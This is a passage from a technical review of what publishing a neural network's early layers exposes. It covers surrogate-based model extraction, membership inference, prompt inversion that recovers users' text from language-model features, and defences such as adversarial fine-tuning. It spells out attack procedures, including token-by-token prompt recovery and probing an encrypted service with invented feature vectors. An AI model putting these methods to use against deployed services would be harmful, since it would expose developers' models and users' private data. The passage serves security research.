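Gecko takes the outputs of 52 layers of a frozen ResNet50, compresses each to 2,000 numbers with a fixed random projection, and joins them into 104,000 features. The private part scales each of the 52 groups by a learned factor and then applies a single layer.

Wei and colleagues tested extraction on Caltech101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. Their attacker sent ImageNet photographs to the service and trained a surrogate on the probabilities the service returned. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy on Caltech101 photographs after 6,400 queries.

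| Target | How the attacker trains the surrogate | Surrogate accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer learning (94.54% accurate) | Starts from the public backbone and trains everything | 93.11 |
| Gecko (95.48% accurate) | Starts from the public backbone and trains everything | 85.71 |
| Gecko | Freezes the public backbone | 83.38 |
| Gecko | Freezes the backbone and the projections | 55.81 |

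With 200 queries or more, training the whole surrogate always worked better for the attacker than freezing the public parts. However, all four surrogates started from the public backbone's weights, so the table doesn't show how an attacker would do without them. A separate test on CIFAR-10 comes closer to measuring this. An attacker who used a different backbone did about as well as one who used the target's own. When many good encoders are already public, releasing one more probably does little to help someone copy a downstream model.

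The 55.81% reflects the limits of the attack more than those of the features, because Gecko's own layer reached 95.48% on the same frozen features. That layer has about 10.5 million weights, and 6,400 unrelated photographs are probably too few to learn it well. By the algebra above, an attacker would need up to 104,001 queries to solve for it, compared with 2,049 for a layer on a ResNet50's final features. Gecko's design therefore requires about fifty times as many queries, but the attack remains possible because Gecko returns exact probabilities, apart from small errors due to the encryption. The experiments used far fewer than 104,001 queries.

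An attacker who broke the rules by submitting invented features could read off the weights. A vector of zeros would reveal the constants, and a vector with a single 1 would reveal the weights for that feature. The server could not easily notice this, because it sees only encrypted numbers.

The difference between 93.11% and 85.71% may exaggerate Gecko's advantage. Each surrogate had the same design as its target, but an attacker could instead use Gecko's outputs to train an ordinary classifier on the backbone's final features. Such a classifier reached 94.54% when trained on real Caltech101 labels, which makes this an obvious attack to try. Wei and colleagues do not report it.

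The best evidence for the shortcut is another comparison on CIFAR-10. With 200 to 5,000 queries, surrogates were 19 to 27 points more accurate when the target used only final-layer features than when it used Gecko's mixture. Both targets had about 100,000 features, so the number of features does not explain the gap. In a related test, surrogates of the Gecko version with the most features were 26 to 29 points less accurate than those of the version with the fewest. That result is harder to interpret because a target with more features also has more weights to learn.

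The largest effect came from exposing the private model's own weights. Wei and colleagues built a model that hid only some of the neurons in its first two layers and left everything else readable. With 5,000 queries, this raised the surrogate's accuracy by 43 to 44 points compared with hiding the whole model. This is almost the reverse of releasing only the early layers, so the size of the effect does not apply there. But the result suggests that layers trained for the private task are much more useful to an attacker than general-purpose ones.

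### Models split between secure and ordinary hardware

Researchers have studied the same question on phones and other devices that store a model. Many processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose contents the device's owner cannot read. Running a whole network inside it can be up to 50 times slower, so several systems protect only some layers and leave the rest in ordinary memory, where an attacker can copy them.

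Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five such schemes in *No Privacy Left Outside*. Their attacker downloads the public model that the developer started from, replaces its layers with whatever the device exposes, and trains the resulting surrogate on the device's answers. The attacker sees only labels and may send fewer queries than 1% of the training set's size. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy for a ResNet18, and its fourth column shows the researchers' own design.

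| Task | Nothing hidden (%) | Last layer hidden (%) | Public backbone, private additions hidden (%) | Everything hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.91 | 87.55 | 31.40 | 19.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.63 | 70.11 | 10.90 | 15.41 |
| STL-10 | 87.45 | 86.03 | 29.19 | 21.66 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 90.78 | 85.65 | 51.95 | 45.41 |

Hiding only the last layer gave little protection. The exposed layers had already learned to separate the classes, so an attacker needed only a few hundred labels to work out which group of features belonged to which class. Hiding the first four layers instead gave about as little protection. Across all twelve combinations of network and task, surrogates were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate under the five schemes as when everything was hidden.

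That ratio depends on a small query budget. With every layer hidden, the CIFAR-10 surrogate had an accuracy of about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. The Caltech101 results suggest that an attacker with thousands of queries and access to probabilities would do much better against a fully hidden model, and the exposed layers would then make less difference.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of a model a developer has to hide before an attack works no better than it would against a fully hidden model. In one version of the test, they hid layers from the output backwards, which leaves the attacker with the first k layers, as an early-layers-only release does. The developer had to hide 82.13% of the computation on average, and the whole network in eight of the twelve cases. The lowest share was 37.46%, for a ResNet18 trained on faces. Hiding layers from the input forwards required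 94.88% on average, so exposing late layers seems to help an attacker more than exposing early ones.

These results suggest that even the first layers of a small network can help someone copy the rest. They do not show how much, because the percentages mark only where the advantage disappeared, not its size just before. The developer had fine-tuned the exposed layers on private data, and the attacker could fill the gaps with later layers from the public model. If only the early layers were released, there might be no public version of the later ones.

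#### Splits with public layers

eNNclave, a system from 2020, avoids exposing private weights. It keeps publicly available pretrained layers in ordinary memory, trains only new final layers and puts these in the TEE. Of the hardware splits described here, it is the closest to a downstream model built on frozen public layers.

In *MirrorNet*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) argue that an attacker could easily retrain the hidden layers in such a system. To demonstrate this, they trained LeNet-5, a very small network, on CIFAR-10 and replaced its last layer with random weights. Retraining for 20 rounds on 1% of the data restored the original accuracy. The layers they kept came from the trained model itself, so the experiment supports their criticism of systems that expose a private model's own layers. It doesn't test eNNclave's design, in which the exposed layers were never trained on the private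 data.

eNNclave's more obvious weakness is accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the exposed layers with public ones lowered accuracy by 34% on average. Freezing public layers doesn't always cost this much, since the classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained on a frozen ResNet50 did well on many tasks. The choice of backbone and the size of the images probably matter a great deal.

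TEESlice, the design Zhang and colleagues propose, also uses a frozen public backbone but adds small private modules alongside it. Each module takes features from one backbone layer and feeds its result into a later one. Only the modules learn from private data, and they run inside the TEE along with a few lightweight backbone operations. This put about 5% of the computation in the TEE on average, with almost no loss of accuracy.

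Surrogates of TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as surrogates of a fully hidden model. Zhang and colleagues describe the two levels of protection as equivalent, and they found no statistically significant difference in a further test with up to 30,000 queries. However, TEESlice was easier to copy than the fully hidden model in eight of the twelve cases. For a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy was 30.87% with TEESlice and 14.62% with the fully hidden model. Both figures are still far below the 87.76% that the attacker reached when the developer hid only the last layer.

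TEESlice has an advantage over a simple split into h and g, where anyone can compute the exact input to g. Its private modules change the features inside the backbone, so an attacker who runs the public backbone alone gets the right features only up to the point where the first module feeds in. The system also encrypts the features that pass between the TEE and the rest of the device.

#### Hidden layers in the middle

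Some systems hide layers in the middle of a network, but the outputs of those layers return to memory that an attacker can read. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *TBNet* that an attacker can observe a hidden layer's inputs and outputs and train a substitute for that layer alone. If the layer outputs 512 numbers, each query gives the attacker 512 values to match instead of a single label. Releasing early layers doesn't create this problem as long as the service returns only final answers.

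Other systems leave all the large layers in ordinary memory but disguise their weights. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the disguised weights in ShadowNet, one of the five schemes they tested, by comparing them with the public model that the developer had started from. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several systems with similar flaws and proposes a stronger disguise that covers the whole model and makes inference 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than with no protection. Anyone who publishes a model's early layers and later disguises the full model should assume that attackers will compare the two.

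### When the attacker recovers the early layers

The power-analysis experiments in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* directly test how the attacker's advantage grows with the number of early layers they know. The attacker trains the missing layers on labelled CIFAR-10 images until the copy is within 1.1 percentage points of the target's accuracy. The target never changes, so the results don't show whether a developer can protect a model by fine-tuning it.

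The attacker needed substantially fewer labelled images for all three networks tested (8, 11 and 21 layers), and the saving grew with the number of layers known. The budget was 50,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Because this attacker learned from correct labels rather than the target's outputs, the saving is in training data, not queries.

The success of the copy's adversarial examples followed the same pattern. Each pixel could change by up to 5/255, and each result is the median of three separately trained copies. The advantage shrinks as the attacker has to train more layers, so it should be fairly small for someone who has only the first few layers of a deep network.

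All the copies were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone does not explain the difference in success. A possible explanation is that the copy's J_h(x), one factor in the gradient of the loss, nearly matches the target's, so the attacker mainly has to estimate the factor that depends on g. With a larger k, the known factor covers more of the network, leaving less to estimate.

In practice, an attacker would struggle to obtain the layers this way. The experiments used simulated, noise-free power measurements, and even then the number needed rose steeply with depth. For VGG-11, approximate recovery of the second layer took 500 measurements, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The incomplete recovery of ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 in computation alone.

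With a realistic amount of noise, more than 12 million measurements of a different network recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second's. Publishing the early layers gives every attacker the exact weights that the simulation could obtain only under ideal conditions.

### Language models with some layers hidden

When a language model is split early, the layers kept private are usually very large. If a developer publishes the first six of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers, the other 74 contain more than 60 billion weights. Huang and colleagues found that those six layers did not usefully help an attacker. They also found that hiding only the last layer gave little protection; as in the image networks, a final layer on its own is easy to replace.

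It is surprising that the first six layers gave no benefit, because the first layers of a small network often did help in the image experiments. In both cases, the exposed layers came from the private model, so independence from the task does not explain the difference. The difference more likely comes from how the attacker filled in the missing layers. In the hardware experiments, the attacker started with pretrained layers from a public relative of the target. In the Llama experiments, the hidden layers started as random weights, and the attacker's roughly 51,000 examples are far too few to train billions of weights from scratch.

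The Llama result is probably the better guide when a developer has never published any version of the later layers. It is a poor guide when the private model is a fine-tuned version of an open one, because the attacker can download the open model and get good starting weights for the hidden layers.

In an intermediate case, an attacker takes the later layers of an unrelated open language model and trains them to work with the published h. If the vectors passing between layers differed in size, the attacker would have to add a layer to convert them. The borrowed layers would at first receive features they weren't trained on. They would still encode much more about language than random weights do, so the poor performance of the Llama copies may understate what an attacker could build. The resulting model might be useful without behaving much like the private one, in which case the attacker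 would have saved some training costs but not really copied g.

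## What layers and features reveal about people's data

Publishing early layers can also compromise the privacy of people whose data the model was trained on or processes. The weights of the published layers h are learned from training data, which may include medical scans or private messages, and an attacker can try to find out whose data was used. The features h(x) are computed from a user's input x, and anyone who obtains them can try to reconstruct it. In image networks, weights reveal more about the training data in layers near the output, while features reveal more about the input in layers near the start.

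### Testing whether a record was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as someone's scan, tries to determine whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' scans, anyone whose scan was in the training set had cancer.

The attack works because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. If a classifier is typically 99% confident on training photos and 80% confident on others, a photo that gets 99.5% was probably in the training set. The public layers don't produce a confidence score, so an attacker who has only h must look for subtler differences in the features.

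Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, scored each layer of a small image network for this risk. They trained the network on half of a dataset. Then, for each layer, they made two versions of the network in which only that layer's weights changed. One version had further training on the private half alone, the other on both halves. For each version they measured the generalisation error, which is the average loss on the outside half minus the average loss on the private half. With E_s for the first version and E_b for the second, the layer's risk is

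R = (E_s − E_b) / E_s

If E_s is 0.5 and E_b is 0.2, the risk score R is 0.6. The first layer had the lowest risk and the last convolutional layer the highest, at 0.63 on two simple datasets and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. However, the score measures how easily a layer overfits during further training, which is not quite the same as what an attacker can learn from its released weights. Mo and colleagues did not run a membership attack.

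Mazzone and colleagues divided a network into exposed layers, whose weights the attacker can read, and secret layers, and tested how much each layer reveals when exposed. Their attacker knows part of the training set and uses it to train a second classifier, which learns from a layer's outputs and gradients to tell members (records in the training set) from non-members. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

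Nearly all of the leakage came from the last layer. On a model of shopping records, an attack on the last layer's outputs was right 90.10% of the time, compared with 55.12% for the layer before it. On a model of handwritten digits, the figures were 64.49% and 50.81%. Adding earlier layers to a later one helped the attacker little. Gradients did help, but computing them requires the loss, which depends on the last layer, and a release of only the early layers keeps that layer private.

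These were mostly small, fully connected networks, and Mazzone and colleagues deliberately shrank some of the training sets to make the models leak more. An ordinary model's early layers should therefore reveal even less on average. Even when average leakage is low, an attacker may be able to detect with near certainty that a few particular people were in the training set.

They also considered attacks that reconstruct training examples, such as a recognisable face for a given name. The attacks they reviewed follow the gradient of the loss back to the input, which requires the first layer. They argued, but did not test, that hiding this layer blocks the attacks. Releasing only the early layers, h, exposes the first layer but not the loss, so the attacks can't run on h alone. An attacker could try a surrogate for the withheld layers, g, but the recovered examples would then reflect the surrogate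 as well as the original.

### Pretraining data in fine-tuned models

In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning hides the pretraining data from an attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model and see its class probabilities.

The attacker pretrains 128 models on random halves of a dataset, fine-tunes each for the downstream task, and runs all of them on one image. About half of the models had that image in their pretraining data. The attacker trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs, then applies it to the target model's output to infer whether the target was pretrained on the image. This can work even when the downstream task doesn't include the image's class. For example, fine-tuned models whose pretraining data included a photograph of a dugong gave higher confidence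 to the labels "elephant" or "platypus" for that photograph.

The table gives the share of members the attack detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. Random guessing would also detect 1% of members. Each "layer" is a group of layers in a ResNet, and the rows without fine-tuning come from an older attack on the pretrained model itself.

| Pretraining data and new task | What the developer retrained | Members detected (%) |
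|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, no new task | Nothing | 60.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet to Caltech101 | New last layer only | 41.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet to Caltech101 | Last two layers (34% of weights) | 26.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet to Caltech101 | Last three layers (96% of weights) | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-100, no new task | Nothing | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | New last layer only | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Last three layers (90% of weights) | 4.7 |
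| CIFAR-100 to pet breeds | Everything | 2.6 |

How much an attacker learns from a detection also depends on what share of the candidates are members. Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 images at the 41.5% detection rate. If 500 are members, the attack flags about 208 of them and 5 non-members, so nearly every flag is right. If only 10 are members, it flags about 4 of them and 10 non-members, so most flags are wrong.

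These rates would probably be lower for a downstream model built on a few public layers. Even when the developer retrained 96% of the weights, those weights started from their pretrained values and may have kept traces of the pretraining data, whereas someone who builds on released early layers has no pretrained later layers to start from. As described, the attack is also impractical against a large model, because the attacker would have to pretrain it more than a hundred times.

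Abascal and colleagues tried to avoid that burden on Transformer-XL, a language model with 283 million parameters, by fine-tuning many copies of one public model. They detected 8.8% of members at the same false-alarm rate on one task and 4.2% on another. These results are weaker than the image results. As they describe it, they trained the attack's classifier on the copies' outputs for the same passages they tested it on, using true membership labels that a real attacker would not have.

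Differential privacy during fine-tuning gave little protection. This method limits each record's influence on training and adds noise to hide the rest. When the developer used it with a strict setting to train a new last layer that sorts CIFAR-100 photographs into broader classes, the share of members the attack detected fell only from 16.1% to 10.7%. The noise protects the fine-tuning data, but the frozen layers had already learned from the pretraining data without it. For images in both datasets, the attack detected 8.5% of members, although the privacy guarantee should have capped this at 1.7%.

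### Memorised text in language models

The image results suggest that early layers are the safest ones to publish, but this may not hold for language models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then estimated how much the changes to each layer from training on a passage helped the model predict that passage. This effect appeared throughout the network but was strongest in the lower layers.

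To check, they set the most influential weights to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing far less than 0.1% of the weights stopped the model from reproducing the sampled passages and barely affected its predictions for other text. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head in the lower layers could do the same.

By contrast, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites a study that reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers while preserving the model's performance. Both findings can be true if reciting a passage depends on steps at both ends of the network, since disrupting either would stop it. These experiments show which parts of the network are needed for recitation, but not that the text is stored there.

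The public layers can't reproduce text by themselves, because they output features instead of words. An attacker would have to add new upper layers, and neither study tests whether memorised passages would then be easier to recover than other text. The Pythia models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and Eichin and colleagues sampled only 32 passages for each category and model. Still, a developer who trained a language model on private text has no good reason to assume that its first layers are free of that text.

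### Working back from features to the input

Publishing h does not expose any user's input by itself, because an attacker also needs that input's features. Someone who has both can look for an input x̂ that produces the same features f:

minimise over x̂: ‖h(x̂) − f‖²

Feature inversion uses almost the same calculation as the feature-matching attack, except that x̂ doesn't have to resemble a source image.

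As in the two-pixel example, the more detail h keeps, the fewer inputs could have produced the same features. Early layers keep a lot of detail, so their features are easy to invert, although the same detail makes these layers hard to exploit for a targeted attack. Mo and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found this pattern in image networks, but they found the opposite for weights.

Public weights let an attacker compute the gradient of the distance between guessed and observed features, test any number of guesses without contacting the service, and generate unlimited pairs of inputs and features to train an inversion network. The attacker can also check whether the recovery worked without seeing the original text. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), the attacker ran the recovered text through the model and compared its features with the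 observed ones. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger if any token was wrong than if all were correct.

### Recovering prompts from language models

In a GPT-style model, the features at each position depend only on the token there and those before it. An attacker with the features for every position can therefore recover the text one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed features. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, recovering a ten-token prompt this way takes at most 1.28 million tries, while testing whole prompts could take around 10⁵¹ tries.

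In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) used gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, they recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. They also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to four bits. On the Llama model, the search tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

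Researchers have proved that, under common conditions, two different prompts almost never produce identical features at the last position, at any finite depth. Even the deepest layers therefore retain the information needed to recover the prompt. However, the proof doesn't provide a fast way to recover it from the last position's features alone, and the researchers' recovery method needs the features from every position.

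Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found that prompts are harder to recover from deeper layers. They searched for all of a prompt's tokens at once, adjusting a vector for each token and replacing each vector with the nearest real token at the end. The table shows their results for 479 short prompts on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack recovered.

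| Layer | Search method | Prompts recovered exactly (%) | Token F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adjusts token vectors directly | 52.61 | 88.22 |
| 8 | Adjusts token vectors directly | 6.05 | 87.86 |
| 8 | Adjusts combinations of basis vectors | 48.23 | 82.61 |
| 16 | Adjusts combinations of basis vectors | 31.73 | 69.13 |
| 24 | Adjusts combinations of basis vectors | 27.35 | 75.32 |
| 32 | Adjusts combinations of basis vectors | 3.97 | 55.97 |

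The direct method worked best at layer 2. At layer 8, its gradients became extremely large, and it added stray characters that prevented most exact matches. Even so, the recovered text had an F1 of 87.86% and would still expose most names and diagnoses. The second method limits the search to keep the gradients stable.

These results probably differ from those of Nikolaou and colleagues because of the search method. On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, their token-by-token search took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first. Early features are easier to invert with a simple method, but a later split point gives little protection against a careful one. A careful method could therefore probably recover more than the 63% of tokens that *LLM-Attack Suite* recovered from GPT-2.

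Long prompts and large models are vulnerable too. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical query with an F1 of 86.88%, but recovered none of their long prompts exactly. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which volunteers each run some of a model's layers and pass the features on. With the layers of Llama-65B divided evenly among four participants, the last participant recovered 88.4% of the tokens on one dataset.

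The attack also worked when the user had privately fine-tuned the model with LoRA. The attacker knew the public base weights and only their own share of the adapter, and estimated the rest of the adapter while recovering the text. On Guanaco-65B, this recovered 85.4% of the tokens. Small private changes to the early layers therefore don't reliably protect users' text.

Keeping h secret would not fully protect people's data. Dong and colleagues trained an inversion network without the weights, using only the features that the model produced for the attacker's own text. The network recovered prompts of about 1,000 tokens with an F1 of 81.6%. For this attack, the attacker needs text similar to the victim's and access to the features the model produces for it. Publishing h removes the need for that access and lets the attacker use the stronger methods.

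### What noise and compression cost

Adding noise to the features can hide the input, but the private layers receive the same noise. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that token-by-token recovery still succeeds if the noise at each position is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidates. For example, if that distance is 0.6, noise shorter than 0.3 does not prevent recovery.

Random noise usually has to be much stronger than the guaranteed limit to stop the attack, because little of it points towards any particular wrong token. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features per position, so random noise with a total length of 1 typically moves the features by only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in any one direction. The right token will usually still be the closest match, even though this noise is over three times the guaranteed limit in the example.

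Qu and colleagues recovered 79.5% of the tokens even after adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature. They concluded that standard defences either severely damage the model's text or make the model far too slow. Dong and colleagues tested reduced numerical precision, random deletion of features and two kinds of noise. They could not stop their inversion network without making the model much less useful.

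Learned compression may offer a better trade-off. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) train the features to carry as little information about the prompt as possible while still supporting the task. They report up to 35% less attack success than with existing defences, which is an improvement but doesn't guarantee that the text stays private. The trade-off should be easier for a narrow task, because a service that only sorts messages into complaints and compliments needs far less of the text than one that answers them.

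### When features are exposed

The risk to users depends on where h runs and who can see its output. If a user runs h on their own phone and sends the features to a server, the server's operator can try to invert them, unless the features are encrypted, as in Gecko. If the user sends the original text or image, the operator already has it, and inversion helps only someone who later steals or receives the features. Services may store features to avoid computing them again, or share them with an outside auditor who checks the model's behaviour.

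A release also affects features stored before it. A company may have kept years of features on the assumption that nobody outside could interpret them. Once it publishes the layers that produced them, anyone with a copy of the features can apply the methods above to them.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored features should have the same legal protection as the text they came from. They contrast this with the Hamburg data protection commissioner's 2024 argument that a language model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerns what a model retains from training, not the features it computes from a user's text. Even if a regulator accepts the argument for the weights of h, a service that stores h(x) may still be storing personal data.

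## Defences for developers who build on public layers

Attackers can study public layers, but a developer who builds on them can still change the downstream model. One approach moves the model's features away from the public ones, so that an attack computed on the public layers no longer works. Another makes the whole network less sensitive to small changes in its input. The first approach works only while attackers can't reproduce the change, so it matters whether a defence has been tested against adaptive attackers, who know how it works and design their attacks around it.

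### Moving the features away from the public ones

In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed unfreezing every layer of a finished downstream model and retraining it with an extra condition. The model must still classify its training images correctly, but its features at the split point must also differ from the public ones:

minimise the classification loss, subject to Σₓ ‖ |W| ∘ (h(x) − h′(x)) ‖ > D

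Here h′ is the retrained version of h, and D is the required distance, summed over the training images. The factor |W| multiplies each feature's difference by the total size of its outgoing weights, so features that the next layer barely uses contribute little.

The defence lowered the success rate of attacks that force a chosen label from 92.6% to 30.87% on the face-recognition model, while accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. On the iris model, the attack success rate fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose slightly. The defence did little against attackers who would accept any wrong label. They still succeeded on 91.45% of face images and 94.83% of iris images. This difference fits the earlier bounds, in which drift spoils a close feature match much sooner than it removes a large disturbance. Retraining the face model took two hours, compared with several minutes for ordinary training.

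The condition does not guarantee that two matched images will be separated, because adding the same amount to every image's features would also meet it. The measured results show that retraining did more than shift all features equally. Even so, a developer should run the attack on the retrained model instead of relying on the distance.

Wang and colleagues argue that the defence has no clear countermeasure because attackers lack the developer's training data, but they did not test an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could train a surrogate model on the service's outputs or try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30.87% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about two in three.

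### Checking answers with pruned copies

Wu and colleagues leave the downstream model unchanged and add a second step that checks its labels. For every pair of classes, they build a small two-class model from the public network and prune it by removing the weights and filters that images of those two classes activate least. For example, when the downstream model labels a photograph "Anna", the system randomly picks five two-class models, each trained to tell Anna from one other person. If any of the five labels the photograph as the other person, the system rejects it.

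Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of Ben so that its features match Anna's. If pruning has disrupted the match, a checker trained on Anna and Carl can only return one of two wrong names. Even if it returns "Anna" half the time, five independent checkers would all return "Anna" only once in 32 attempts on average.

The table shows tests by Wu and colleagues on 83 faces and 43 traffic signs. Wang and colleagues also proposed input dropout, which deletes random pixels, classifies the image three times and takes the majority answer.

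| Defence | Faces: accuracy (%) | Faces: forced label (%) | Faces: any wrong label (%) | Signs: accuracy (%) | Signs: forced label (%) | Signs: any wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 92.5 | 99.8 | 96.5 | 43.5 | 95.2 |
| Input dropout | 49.0 | 4.8 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 2.3 | 40.9 |
| Feature distance | 95.1 | 20.6 | 79.0 | 94.0 | 8.4 | 62.7 |
| Pruned checkers | 91.6 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 92.9 | 5.6 | 8.1 |

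The checkers are by far the best of the three at stopping wrong labels, but they do this by rejecting images, which leaves those images unclassified. A face login can ask for another photograph, but a car that rejects an image of a stop sign still has to recognise the sign.

Classifying an image on one processor core took 2.11 seconds instead of 0.54. The reported 3% increase in memory looks too low. It includes 14.25 MB for recording which weights to remove, which is about enough for one checker, but there is a checker for each of the 3,403 pairs that 83 people make. Separate records for all the checkers would take about 48 GB. The reported setup time of 36 minutes is also less than a second per checker, so it probably doesn't cover them all.

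Wu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. When the attacker had exact copies of the pruned models, its success rate rose from 8.5% to 80.1% for causing any wrong label and from 6.1% to 26.2% for forcing a chosen label. When the attacker knew the method but not how heavily each layer had been pruned, the rates were 40.0% and 10.1%. These rates seem to be for a single checker, and fooling five random ones should be harder. But the paper's conclusion that the system stays robust is hard to accept without a test against five. Much of the protection also seems to depend on keeping the pruning secret.

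### Adversarial fine-tuning

In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the training images to cause errors and trains the model to give the correct labels anyway:

minimise over the weights: the average over images of max L(g(h(x + δ)), y), with δ within the budget

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on images that have been altered to cause errors. Finding an effective alteration δ for an image takes several gradient steps. With seven steps per image, each round of training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

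Ban and Dong tested their attack, L4A, on models trained this way. The table gives the average error over ten tasks for a ResNet50 pretrained with SimCLRv2, under the noise variant of the attack.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Error under L4A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 77.80 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 68.91 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 30.04 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 31.60 |

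The 68.91% figure is for a model with adversarial pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that adversarial fine-tuning fails. Nearly all the protection came from the developer's own fine-tuning, and starting from robust public layers added little.

Ban and Dong don't give the clean error of the adversarially fine-tuned models, but it is probably no higher than the 21.95% error that another perturbation caused on them. Clean error after ordinary fine-tuning was 13.59%. L4A probably still added at least eight points to the adversarially fine-tuned models' error. Some single-task results look mislabelled, because the error under attack on CIFAR-100 is lower than the ordinary model's clean error, but this wouldn't affect the averages. Ban and Dong computed the perturbations on the pretrained network, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who imitates the fine-tuning.

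### Gen-AF

Adversarial fine-tuning can damage the pretrained features that made the public layers worth using. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this with a two-stage method called Gen-AF.

The first stage is adversarial fine-tuning with a learning rate 50 times lower for the encoder than for the new classifier. It also penalises changes in how images relate to each other in the feature space. If images of two cats are close together and an image of a truck is far from both, the same should be true of their attacked versions.

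The second stage is meant to recover accuracy. The developer slightly changes the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on attacked images rises. A layer contributes little to robustness if the loss hardly rises. The developer then uses clean images to retrain the 20% of layers that contribute least, keeping the rest frozen.

Zhou and colleagues applied Gen-AF to ResNet18 encoders pretrained in ten ways and tested them on six tasks, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. For the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy averaged 81.1% on clean images, 73.1% under L4A's noise variant and 70.7% under AdvEncoder, which changes an image's fine detail. In the worst case under L4A, the accuracy of a classifier of animal photographs fell from 87.89% to 30.41%.

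Gen-AF's apparent nine-point gain in clean accuracy is measured against a suspiciously weak baseline. With ordinary training, the same encoders averaged only 71.8% overall and about 71% on the house-number task SVHN, where Ban and Dong's ordinary fine-tuning of a larger ResNet reached 97.4%. Gen-AF lowered accuracy when the baseline was strong. The average fell from 93.1% to 85.5% for encoders both pretrained and tested on CIFAR-10.

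Gen-AF compares well with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. On STL-10, with a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet, Gen-AF reached 68.69% accuracy on clean images and 65.48% under the L4A attack, compared with 50.79% and 50.59% for TRADES. In a separate timing test, Gen-AF took 20.9 seconds per round of training, compared with 60.9 for TRADES.

Part of that saving probably comes from computing the attacked images only once, before training begins, as the published algorithm does. Standard adversarial training keeps recomputing them as the weights change. The final model has therefore never trained on attacks against itself. An adaptive attacker could apply Gen-AF to the same public encoder with similar data and attack the resulting model, but none of the main experiments tests this.

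Gen-AF can also weaken a backdoor in a downloaded encoder. The backdoor's success rate fell from 98.64% to 3.24% on traffic signs, but was still 30.74% on house numbers. Researchers have since proposed other defences for public encoders, including one in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026).

### Why early layers matter for robustness

All of these fine-tuning methods can change the early layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) tests how much that matters by resetting some blocks of layers in ordinary image networks and retraining them adversarially while the rest stay frozen. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early blocks made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. In a ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after the first seven layers. On ImageNet, the middle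 blocks of a ResNet-50 mattered too, so the layers that need retraining may extend deeper in larger networks.

The four-pixel filter with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) suggests why adversarial training may help less when the early layers are frozen. Its response to the clean image was 0.1, and an attacker could shift that by 0.2, twice the signal. An attacker can shift the response of a filter with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) by the same amount, but its response to a strong edge with brightness 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 is 1.2, six times the shift. Adversarial training can make the early layers rely more on filters of the second kind. If those layers are frozen, the private layers receive features in which the disturbance may already be larger than the signal.

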